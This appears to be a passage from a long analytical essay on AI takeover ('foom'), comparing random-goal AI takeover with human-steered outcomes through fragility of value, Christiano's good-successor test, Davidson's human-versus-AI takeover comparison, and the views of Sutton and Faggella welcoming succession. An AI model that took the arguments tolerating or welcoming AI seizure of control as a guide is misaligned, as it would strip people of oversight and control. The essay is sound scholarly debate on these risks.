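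A foom might produce several winners instead of one. Whether this is better depends on how value scales with resources. Suppose each winner independently has a 10% chance of having good goals. With a single winner, there is a 10% chance that everything goes well. With ten winners who divide the galaxies equally, on average one has good goals and controls a tenth of the galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, the expected value is the same in both cases. But if a tenth of the galaxies is enough for a nearly ideal future, ten winners are much better, because the chance that at least one has good goals is 65%. This assumes that the other winners respect its share and don't fill their own with suffering.

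The second premise, that the winner's goals decide what happens, mostly follows from the orthogonality thesis, since a superintelligence may know what is good without caring about it. But goals also differ in how many resources they require. An AI that wants at least one paperclip can have it and leave everyone else in peace, unlike an AI that wants as many as possible. An AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a single solar system might let others have the rest in exchange for fairly little.

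A random foom might produce an AI whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources, which should make people less confident that it would consume everything. This isn't very reassuring, though, because an AI with many goals needs only one open-ended goal to have a use for all the remaining resources. If 99 of its goals are satisfied with one star and the hundredth is to compute ever more digits of pi, most of the universe will go to computing pi.

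### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's version depends mostly on the third premise. He argued in 2009 that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morality. He included the standards people use to criticise and improve their morality, so he wasn't asking for a future that preserved the opinions of 2009. He expected a good future to be full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he couldn't understand.

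Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition would work out which experience is best and then repeat it until the end of time. He gave two similar cases. A mind that wants the right feelings but doesn't care what they are about will feel that it is making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. If a mind wants real discoveries but places no value on experience, it will make them with nobody there to enjoy them. In each case, one missing value ruins the future even though the mind has the others. He thought more than one omission would do this, but not every omission.

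One objection is that any capable agent would develop boredom on its own, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways to reach its goals. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. Someone who has a thousand dinners to eat in a town, and wants only the best food, might try fifty restaurants and then return to the best one for the other 950. Exploring is useful until the likely gain from trying somewhere new no longer outweighs missing a meal at the best restaurant found so far. Humans would still get bored and want something new after that, but a purely practical agent would have no reason to develop that kind of boredom.

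People can also deny that the repeated experience would be a tragedy. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience counts, might call it ideal. The example persuades only people who already value variety, though most people probably do.

The strongest objection is that modern AI learns from examples, whereas in the cases Yudkowsky describes, somebody writes out a list of human values and leaves one off. A model that has learned about human life from an enormous amount of writing is unlikely to have overlooked boredom or friendship altogether. It may get some details wrong, but the resulting future could still be wonderful.

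The second part of the objection is that small errors are fatal only if they become permanent. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep correcting it, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. This is a strong point about slow change, but it doesn't apply to a random foom, which by definition leaves people no influence over the final goals.

The first part still applies, and the best reply to it is that powerful optimisers search for extremes. The cat classifier described earlier is reliable enough on ordinary photographs, but when a program searches all possible images for the one the classifier scores highest, it often finds a strange pattern that no person would call a cat. A learned idea of a good life could fail in the same way if a superintelligence redesigned the whole universe to score as highly as possible on it. How badly it fails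 depends on how large the error is, which values it affects and how hard the AI optimises. The fragility of human values is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody has measured it.

### A target made of many parts

Forethought's essay, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the idea more exact by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, which might include happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. In its toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the average value of the future with *n* factors is 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and three quarters of all futures fall below 0.034, about 7% of the 99.9th-percentile value.

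The argument depends on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.07 if the scores are multiplied, but 0.74 if they are averaged. Forethought supports multiplying by comparing the future with an individual life. Someone with good health, good friends and plenty of money may still have a poor life because of severe depression. The comparison is reasonable for factors that people can't do without, but it works less well where one good can partly replace another, as when a somewhat less varied world is also a happier one.

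Moorhouse and MacAskill test whether good futures are a small target by describing a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. By many moral theories, this future still falls far short of the best people could achieve.

The target is small partly because so many resources are available. Under a linear theory, twice as many resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. If an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody used the other galaxies well, it would achieve one 20-billionth of the best achievable value under such a theory. The best uses of resources may also be far better than typical good ones, which would make the target even smaller. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half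 of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Theories that put an upper limit on value sound more forgiving, but Forethought finds that most of them aren't.

- If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, human civilisation is such a small part of it that each further galaxy adds about as much as the one before. The theory then behaves like a linear one.
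- If the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes, and is low enough, one modest civilisation might come close to it. But suppose the theory totals good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. Once the good things have reached their limit, more of them add nothing, while every bad thing still counts. By Forethought's calculation, spending even one part in 10²² of all resources on bad things could keep a huge civilisation from reaching half of the best achievable value.
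- If the theory sets bad things against good ones first and then applies a low limit to the balance, good futures are easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a narrow and rather implausible class of theories.

The linear theories also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will take this as a reason to reject such theories, and it is a good reason to be cautious about any argument that depends on them.

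The fractions are also easy to misread. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one needn't be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. Soares's bins help here because several compare a future with familiar kinds of life. A future in the "Pretty Good" bin could still waste nearly all of its potential.

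### What undirected processes produce

One objection to the fourth premise is that an undirected process may tend towards good values, even if they are a small target, since evolution has already produced creatures who value love, art and fairness. Yudkowsky replies that we judge evolution's result by the values it gave us. This is like choosing the winning lottery number after the draw. Evolution's success with humans is therefore weak evidence that another undirected process would suit us equally well.

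Evolution might still do better than other undirected processes. In a comment on his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky estimated which human traits would recur in an evolved alien species and in an out-of-control AI.

| Trait | Evolved aliens | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| A lasting desire for novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

Soares agrees that evolved minds should have more in common with us. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants, and human kindness seems to have come from an unusual combination of conditions. Our ancestors needed allies outside their families, couldn't calculate exactly what each favour was worth, and developed too quickly for natural selection to shrink their sympathies again. Some aliens may have gone through something similar. AI developers select for skill at tasks, and Soares sees no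 reason why that would produce the same by-products. He also doesn't think developers could fix this by putting AIs in a pen and rewarding them for reproducing, because the AIs and the pen would differ from animals and their world in too many ways.

This part of his case is the most vulnerable to new evidence. Soares was arguing in 2022 about AI built by something like current methods, and people still disagree about whether training on human writing makes models' goals more human than he expected. If it does, a random foom starting from such a model might score closer to his aliens, or above them.

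### Minds that feel nothing

Soares also thinks that many advanced minds may have no experiences at all. He puts the odds at two or three to one that few technologically advanced alien species are sentient, though he sees about a one-in-four chance that he is making a huge mistake in his thinking on this. He is more pessimistic about AI. If someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, he is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% would be conscious.

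He uses a thought experiment to show that intelligence could exist without experience. A time machine performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips and, if it hasn't, resets time and tries another series. The machine doesn't plan or feel anything, but anyone watching the final run would see factories going up and the machine surviving every attack, as if a brilliant planner were at work.

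The example shows that steering the future doesn't logically require experience. We learn much less from it about minds that anyone could build, because those minds would have to get their results by thinking instead of through the time machine's unlimited attempts.

Soares has a separate argument against judging by behaviour. Suppose a sneeze matters morally only because of the silent thought "I sneezed" that follows it. A dog sneezes for the same reasons as a person, but that doesn't show the dog has the thought. Similarly, an alien might flinch from injury as we do but lack whatever happens in us afterwards. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to confident denials of consciousness. Soares bases his percentages on a partial theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out, so nobody else can check them.

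The percentages matter because a future may have value only if it contains sentient beings. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist, though he wasn't certain that an intelligence without experience was possible. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that alignment work has no clear value on utilitarian grounds, but concedes that the case for this work is much stronger if it makes future beings more likely to be conscious. It adds that people who rely on this claim should prove it, which nobody has done.

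Soares isn't sure that consciousness is essential. He can imagine that a universe with humans alone would be worse than one where humans trade with unconscious crystals that have a fascinating history and a weird culture. He guesses that the most common advanced aliens are like this, unconscious but worthwhile. The AI he fears would be unconscious and also do nothing interesting.

Sharing our values can also make a mind more dangerous. Aliens that evolved consciousness are more likely to have goals that involve it, so they might fill galaxies with joy or with suffering. An AI indifferent to consciousness is less likely to do either on purpose. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst non-human futures to come from conscious aliens. He guesses that the overlap in values helps on balance and that cruel species are fairly rare. He admits, though, that humans are the only example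 and have a record of sadism. He puts the chance of a Strong Dystopia below 0.5% in all four futures, because that would require something working to make matters as bad as possible.

Whether the overlap is worth the risk depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose an alien future has a 30% chance of being worth +100, a 10% chance of being worth −100, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is +20, which is better than a universe of paperclips worth zero. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, the expected value becomes −10, and the paperclips are better. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could therefore accept the rest of Soares's view and still reverse the lower half of his ranking.

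### Whether human influence helps

Even if very few possible futures are good, a good one can be likely if someone aims for it well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aircraft as an example. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. Nobody is aiming for a good future in a random foom, whereas somebody might be if humans are alongside.

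How much this helps depends on whether people would aim at the right thing. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments for and against moral agreement, he now says 5–10%. If a random foom were worth about nothing unless it produced the best achievable future, it would need a 5–10% chance of producing that future to match his estimate. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers all futures in which humanity survives, including those that people steer badly or not at all.

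Moorhouse and MacAskill have several reasons for staying as low as 10%. People who disagree about morality often support the same policies today, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could disappear once technology can serve each purpose separately. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be constant bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who values satisfied desires would see little value in it. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, so people's views could still move much further apart, just as two people who leave the same spot must be close together after walking ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

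Past moral progress is only mildly encouraging. Much of it came from people demanding better treatment for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and someone could design digital minds that never complain, even when they are wronged.

The fragility argument is also a problem for its supporters because it can apply to humans as well as AIs. Carlsmith observes that the thinking behind AI risk tends to lead people to distrust more and more agents, including humans, with the power to optimise the universe for their own values. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, then your neighbour's ideal future may be worthless to you. The case against a random foom works only if value is fragile enough that an AI's errors would ruin the future, but robust enough that the differences between people's values would not.

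Both can be true if people's values are much closer to one another than to an AI's. That is easier to believe of an AI that maximizes paperclips than of one that learned most of its concepts from human writing. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, even setting aside the dangers of human power. If an AI's values differ from yours no more than a stranger's do, the AI is no worse a choice than the stranger, at least as far as values go.

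### Accepting only some of the premises

People who reject one of the premises don't have to give up the whole argument.

| What someone rejects | What still follows about a random foom |
|---|---|
| The winner controls vast resources | It could still be a disaster on Earth, but most of the universe would remain open to others |
| The winner's goals decide what happens | It should end up much the same as any other foom, whoever started it |
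| A good future needs many specific goals | A near miss would be good enough, but goals as remote as paperclips would still waste almost everything |
| Undirected processes rarely produce good goals | It has a real chance of going well, and human influence adds less |
| Human influence makes good goals likelier | It would probably go badly, but so would the alternative |

The third row matters most for the comparison, because the case against a random foom doesn't need a claim as strong as Yudkowsky's fragility thesis. That thesis is about goals that are slightly wrong, while an unsteered foom could easily produce goals nothing like ours. Someone who thinks an AI's goals only have to be roughly right can still object to leaving them to chance.

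Fragility can make human influence less important. Let *h* be the chance that a foom with humans alongside goes well, *m* the chance that a random foom does, and *V* the value at stake. Human influence is worth (*h* − *m*) × *V*. If very few possible futures are good, *h* might be 10% and *m* close to zero, so human influence is worth about a tenth of *V*. If more are good, *h* might be 90% and *m* 40%, so it is worth half of *V*. With these invented numbers, an optimist about the future has more reason than a pessimist to want humans involved. The optimist would have little reason to only if *m* were nearly as high as *h*, which would mean that good goals tend to appear whether or not anyone aims for them.

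## Views on which human involvement matters less, or does harm

Some writers think *m*, the chance that a random foom goes well, is higher than the usual argument assumes, because an AI might end up with worthwhile goals even if nobody chose them. Others think *h*, the chance that a foom with humans alongside goes well, is lower than the argument assumes, because they distrust the people who would choose the AI's goals.

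### Which AIs would make good successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs people should be happy to hand the world to. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's. He guessed, very tentatively, that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover about a quarter of the value people would lose by failing to align AI. He thought more reflection might move that figure to zero or above 90%.

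An AI can matter morally without being a good successor. If it can suffer, people shouldn't mistreat it, but what it would do with the galaxies depends on what it wants. Christiano feared that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of whatever it chose to do. People who think of AIs as children imagine them filling space with some strange kind of art, but he thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling it with some strange kind of profit. A company might also make such an AI seem more human than humans, and anyone who objected would then look like a monster.

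Christiano still argued that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a thought experiment he admitted was "completely insane". Suppose people simulate an Earth, rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then show its members the real world and give them control of it. As software, they might think a thousand times faster than we do, so any AI they built would have less of an advantage over them and they would have a better chance of aligning it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get another from whoever had simulated it. Christiano thought this exchange would be much better than everyone accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

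The obvious problem is that selfish civilisations would keep their own world and take a second one. Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilisation first, and handing over control only if it would do the same in our position. If a tenth of civilisations pass, the simulators need about ten attempts, so the project takes about ten times the resources. The test has to be demanding, because a civilisation that would give its world to anyone is no better than one chosen at random. Christiano also suggested that generosity could be in our own interest, because we can't be sure we aren't the simulated civilisation taking the test.

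The outcome then depends on how good the test is. If a civilisation that passes by deceit is worth nothing, the handover beats the original gamble only if fewer than one in ten of those that pass are deceitful. Nobody knows how to judge an alien society that reliably. The scheme also involves a lot of human choice, because people set up the evolution, inspect the results and reject most of the candidates. The scheme is a decent argument that an unaligned AI could deserve the world, but nobody runs the test in a random foom. Christiano strongly preferred an aligned AI because it would leave people free to change their minds. In November 2026 he was calling for a pause until alignment improves.

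### Whether AI values would be worse than ours

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett objects to what he calls a stereotyped image, in which AIs have alien or "random" preferences unless people take extraordinary trouble to align them. In the discussion of that essay, he gives three reasons why unaligned AIs might produce more value by utilitarian standards than humans would: most humans aren't utilitarians; consciousness doesn't seem to be rare, so AIs may well care about it too; and AIs that learn from human data will probably share our moral concepts, if not our exact preferences. He has also pointed to factory farming as a sign of how low the human standard is.

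Barnett also argues that unaligned AIs might have more total welfare than humans would, because alignment might make a small human population very rich, whereas unaligned AIs might be far more numerous and individually poorer. Suppose each mind's welfare is the natural logarithm of its share of resources. Ten billion people sharing 10¹⁵ units would have 100,000 each and a total welfare of about 1.2 × 10¹¹. Ten trillion AIs would have only 100 units each, but their total welfare would be 400 times as high. The argument holds only if the AIs have experiences and total welfare is what matters.

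The best reply in the same discussion is that most value will come from somebody trying to create it. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value per unit of computing power than one that happens to be conscious while doing a job. If the difference is a hundredfold, a human future that spends 10% of its computing power on wonderful lives and the rest on ordinary business is worth 10.9 times as much as an AI future that is all ordinary business. Reaching 10% might not be hard, because people who mainly want status may prefer land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply to those who care about using it well.

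Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that does it for others. That is true of each blissful mind, but selfish agents have little reason to create more of them. The commenter also doubted that current training gives AIs preferences about their own experiences, and expected it to give them preferences about outcomes in the world instead.

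Another commenter, Rohin, offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values, all built from human moral concepts. Humans hold a random selection that includes Rohin's values, and unaligned AIs hold another random selection. If each side holds a thousand sets and divides its resources equally among them, Rohin's values get a thousandth of a human future. They have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among the AIs' values, so their expected share of an AI future is a millionth. The model assumes that values almost identical to Rohin's are worthless, which is the fragility assumption again, and that the AIs' values are drawn at random, which Barnett disputes. It still supports the more modest point that AIs could share human moral concepts without sharing many human goals.

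Barnett also doesn't expect a foom in which one AI takes everything. He expects unaligned AIs to get jobs, property and legal rights, and to trade with people because they gain more from trading than from fighting. His case is stronger for that world than for a random foom, because people in it would still have something to bargain with. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he now has a commercial interest in the subject.

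Human involvement could also be bad for the AIs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if AIs deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both creating dangerous unaligned ones and mistreating them. Shaping a mind so that it wants to serve, and stopping it whenever it doesn't, would be a terrible thing to do to a person. This is a serious reason for caution about creating such minds. But a random foom wouldn't reliably prevent such mistreatment, because an AI indifferent to suffering might create workers that feel pain if pain were the most efficient way to guide them. It wouldn't need the workers' goodwill, and nobody could make it stop.

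### Succession, predicted and welcomed

Some people go beyond tolerating a takeover by AI and welcome it as the next stage in the history of intelligence. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in September 2025 that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
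2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

This is a prediction, and most people who worry about foom would accept steps 2 and 3. Step 1 describes the present and could change, as it partly did for nuclear weapons. Step 4 is less certain than it looks, because the cleverest people rarely rule human societies. But the difference between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide to the effects of a large gap in ability, and it supports Sutton's view. His conclusion also allows the successors to be augmented humans, so a foom in which people enhanced or uploaded themselves would fulfil his prediction as well as a random one would.

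Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the succession of humans by AI. He sees AI as part of a great transition from things that copy themselves to things designed by minds, and he says people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. He points out that parents can't dictate their children's whole lives. He also accepts that succession could turn out well or badly.

Inevitability would not make succession good. Everyone dies, but people still prefer to die at ninety rather than thirty. If succession is certain, people can still influence its timing and the character of the successor, so their choices matter more. Sutton's comparison with children also suggests some human involvement, because parents who don't plan their children's careers still spend years teaching them not to hurt anyone.

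Robin Hanson has a better argument for being relaxed about AI values. He argues that our distant descendants will have values that would shock us even if nobody builds advanced AI, just as ours would have shocked people a few thousand years ago. AIs that come out of our civilisation are descendants too, so in essays from 2023 he treated much of the fear of AI as fear of the future in general. If values would also drift far from ours in an aligned future, the fair comparison is between two futures whose values are both foreign to us. Hanson does worry about some changes in values, though, and has since written a great deal about "cultural drift", his worry that human cultures are now changing in harmful directions with too little to correct them.

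The usual response is that much of the apparent change is in methods. Modern people have more shelter, company and food than cave dwellers did, but a cave dweller who heard that we have no caves, campfires or hunting might conclude that we had lost our shelter, company and food. The wants that evolution built into us have changed much less, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have them. This argument works well for the past but less well for the far future, when people may be able to edit those wants or live as software. Even so, people in a society that edits itself over generations can notice that something has gone wrong and argue about it, whereas a random foom might bring as much change in a year and give no one a chance to object.

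Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market research company Emerj, has popularized the slogan "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He looks mainly for a successor that is conscious and keeps exploring and creating new kinds of value. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco.

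Faggella's "should" is therefore conditional, and a random foom might not meet the conditions. Someone would have to find out how to recognise consciousness in a machine and then refuse to launch any machine that lacked it. Faggella opposes a reckless race to build AI and favours international governance until people better understand what they are creating. Although he wants humans to give up control eventually, he asks for a great deal of human involvement first.

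### When the human is the danger

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI seizing the world for itself with a person or small group using obedient AI to seize it. He repeats his concern about human takeover in *AI-enabled coups*, which suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI.

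He first argues that, on average, today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than humans do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can repeatedly reward an AI for kindness and monitor it far more closely than any society monitors its members.

But even if the average AI has better values than the average human, the AIs that seize power could be worse than the humans who do, because an average member of either group would not seize the world. As an invented example, suppose scores for the quality of values follow a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AIs. The AIs' scores are more spread out because we know much less about what future AIs will want. If everyone who scores below −1 would seize power,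 16% of each group would do so. The humans in that 16% average −1.53, and the AIs average −2.05.

Davidson rejects part of this picture. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its respect for rules and other people's rights, and less on its long-term goals. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still succeed in making it care about good things. Suppose instead that, in each group, the 16% with the least respect for rules seize power, and respect for rules has a correlation of 0.3 with good values. The AIs that take over then average about 0.1 on good values, and the humans about −0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the AIs have worse values than the humans only if the correlation is above about two thirds.

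The correlation may well be higher for humans. Davidson expects people who seize absolute power to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and he thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge. Humans are also less competent and might mishandle threats from other powerful agents, though a ruler who listened to AI advisers could avoid this. However, a human ruler with unlimited wealth has less to gain from hurting people.

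Davidson also acknowledges the weakest part of his case, which is that future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks. These tasks reward drives such as making progress every minute and doing nothing the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives could fill the future with something almost worthless to people. He still expects such AIs to keep some of their training in kindness, and to create a lot of value even if they waste much of the future. He ends by "honestly leaning towards" the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

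Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong raised two strong objections. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy, as it might be for models that mostly imitate people and get a little training in good behaviour. But if alignment is hard, evhub argued, the AIs that take over will be the ones whose values went badly wrong, and evhub expected the growing use of reinforcement learning to make this case more likely. Another commenter argued that AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. On this view, most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as an audience in a tyrant's case, depends on other people.

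One reply is that conquerors have so far kept people alive partly because they needed them. A ruler who could replace any person with a funnier, friendlier or more obedient AI might do so. This possibility is disturbing, but it requires the ruler to prefer the replacements, and a few surviving humans would leave some chance of a better society later, which extinction would not.

Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious…*, argues that rule by one person with a loyal superintelligence would probably turn out well. He thinks power has corrupted people in the past because it was never secure. Monarchs lived with the threat of torture and death, and their advisers lied to them. He gives the example of a regional party chief who promised Khrushchev three times as much meat, and slaughtered so many animals to deliver it that production collapsed in later years.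 Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He expects most people to become better rulers as a result, over decades or centuries. He gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes, and a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person gets the power and the result is horrible too. He still considers one ruler only the best of several bad options, and would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence.

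Herd is right that no past ruler had anything like this security, so history is weaker evidence than it seems. But his claims about psychology are speculative. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* replied that moral growth usually comes from discomfort, and asked what would become of a three-year-old who got whatever they wanted from an AI and met no challenge they hadn't requested. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that people reflect less when they have no equals to argue with. He also said the route to the top selects for the wrong people, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples.

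All this makes a strong case against a foom that serves one person, but a much weaker one against keeping humans alongside in general, because people can share power. MacAskill thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but that five democracies building superintelligence together are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all five turning authoritarian would be 0.24%. The risks aren't independent, but the partners would also have reason to write rules that stop the AI from helping any one leader stage a coup.

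Davidson's AI also differs from the product of a random foom, because its developers tried hard to give it good values and partly succeeded. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where alignment only just failed with one where it only just worked. An AI from the world where it only just failed could easily be better than a dictator, but we can infer little from that about an AI whose goals nobody influenced.

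### If there is a truth about what is good

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and a random foom might then correct its own goals. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2014 that reason can take people beyond their evolved attitudes, to the principle that everyone's good counts equally. They think some people came to care about distant strangers through reasoning, because there is no obvious evolutionary explanation for that concern. If so, a superintelligence that reasons better than people might make further moral progress.

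The argument works only if the AI discovers what is good and then acts on it. Discovery is the easier step, but it isn't certain. Perhaps nobody can fully understand why agony is bad without having felt pain, in which case a superintelligence that felt nothing would lack some of the evidence. Agreement among humans would be weak evidence of what such a mind would conclude. Herd expects most people to settle, after enough reflection, on something like a libertarian form of utilitarianism, but he derives this from motives that most humans already share. A commenter in the debate with Herd compared his confidence to a Christian's confidence that people with endless time would eventually turn to God.

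Getting an AI to act on moral facts is harder than getting it to know them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge something to be good without being at least somewhat moved to pursue it. If so, an AI that really made moral judgements would be somewhat moved by them. But it could work out everything that follows from the true moral theory, and predict every judgement a good person would make, without making any such judgement itself. If moral judgements don't have to move anyone, the AI could make them and carry on making its titanium cubes. Either way, knowledge alone doesn't get the AI to act, which is the orthogonality thesis applied to moral facts.

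A realist can answer that being rational includes responding to reasons, so an AI that ignored the strongest reason there is would be less than fully intelligent. That may be the right way to use the word "rational", but someone could still build a system that is excellent at achieving its goals and poor at responding to reasons, and a foom selects for skill at achieving goals.

Realism would raise *h* as well as *m*, because if a superintelligence can discover what is good, people with a superintelligent adviser can ask it. The gap between the two closes only if the AI is at least as likely as the people to act on the answer.

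### What would have to be true

Christiano's and Barnett's ideas would make a random foom as good as one with humans alongside only if AIs whose goals nobody chose wanted futures about as valuable as the ones people would create on purpose, and kept wanting them through every round of self-improvement. Christiano's guess of a quarter is well below the 0.9 he required of a good successor.

A defender of succession would need to show either that undirected AIs will have the qualities that make a successor worth having, or that our descendants will lose those qualities to the same extent. Sutton's prediction, even if correct, does not establish either.

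The case against human rulers depends on who they are. Suppose a future shared among humans is worth 0.6, one under a dictator 0.1, and one produced by a random foom 0.3. The random foom is then better only if having humans alongside leads to dictatorship more than 60% of the time. If the random foom's future is worth 0.05 instead, even certain dictatorship is better than the foom.

The moral realist's argument holds only if moral truth exists, an AI that started with arbitrary goals finds it, and finding it changes what the AI does before the AI locks its goals in place. Even then, the result might be bad for humans. If the true morality requires only as much happiness as possible, an AI that followed it might replace us with happier beings.

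## How much human influence is enough, and whether it could last

After a foom, people might control all the galaxies within reach, a small share of them, or none. A small share could be nearly as good as the whole, depending on what people value. Whether they could keep it is a separate problem.

### One per cent of the galaxies

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity could expect to keep if AI took control, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies could be settled from Earth. That is a fifth of Forethought's figure for the number a civilisation could affect, but both are enormous. Suppose humans direct 1% of the 4 billion and an AI with other goals directs the rest. If every galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, about 200 billion, the human share would contain a billion stars for each person alive today.

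Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so value rises in proportion to resources. Let *q* be the value of an average galaxy in the AI's 99%, relative to one in the human 1%. The future is worth 0.01 + 0.99*q* times what it would be worth if humans directed everything. If the AI makes only paperclips, *q* is zero and 99% of the value is lost. If *q* is a quarter, the future is worth about 26%, nearly all of it from the AI's galaxies. If the AI's galaxies contain enough suffering to push *q* below about −0.01, the future is worse than an empty universe, despite the value of the human part.

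Suppose a single galaxy can satisfy every human want. People's 1% share is then 40 million times as much as they need, and losing the other 99% leaves them almost no worse off. This is roughly the position of anyone who cares mainly about their family, their friends and a flourishing human civilisation.

Other theories fall in between. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of stars, every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Counting from a single star, 1% of the galaxies then provides about 90% of the value of all of them, and one galaxy provides 54%. Under average utilitarianism, value depends on the average welfare of all minds, so paperclips do no harm, but a large population of miserable AI workers would lower the average. Under theories that total good and bad things separately, any suffering in the AI's galaxies also counts, even if people already have all the good things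 that matter. So a small share is enough only if the rest of the universe is harmless or people don't care what happens there.

These differences affect which bargains people should accept, even if they agree on every fact about AI. Suppose an AI offers humans a guaranteed 1% of the galaxies, and the alternative is a gamble between everything and nothing. A total utilitarian who places no value on the AI's galaxies should gamble if the chance of winning is above 1%. Someone who needs only one galaxy should take the guarantee even if the chance of winning is 99%.

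People who want little now might also come to want more. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter can support only a limited amount of computation, so people with a small share could never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AIs. They would also run out of energy sooner once the stars had burned out, since a civilisation that uses energy at a constant rate lasts a hundredth as long on a hundredth of the energy.

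### What it would cost to spare people

Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would not leave them even the Earth. Some people expect it would, because an AI with billions of galaxies would lose little by sparing one planet. According to the post, such an AI would have no reason to choose between the energy in living things and the energy of the sun, since it could take both. If it enclosed the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a second that could rival the first. Trade wouldn't save them, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

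In the comments, Christiano objected that Soares had given no numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. He argued that an AI that cared even very slightly about people would therefore spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

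On this argument, an AI spares people if it would give up a larger share of its resources for their survival than sparing them requires. If it would give up a millionth and sparing them requires a billionth, it is willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. But as Christiano noted, a slight preference against having people around would be just as decisive, because the AI would also have the resources to act on it.

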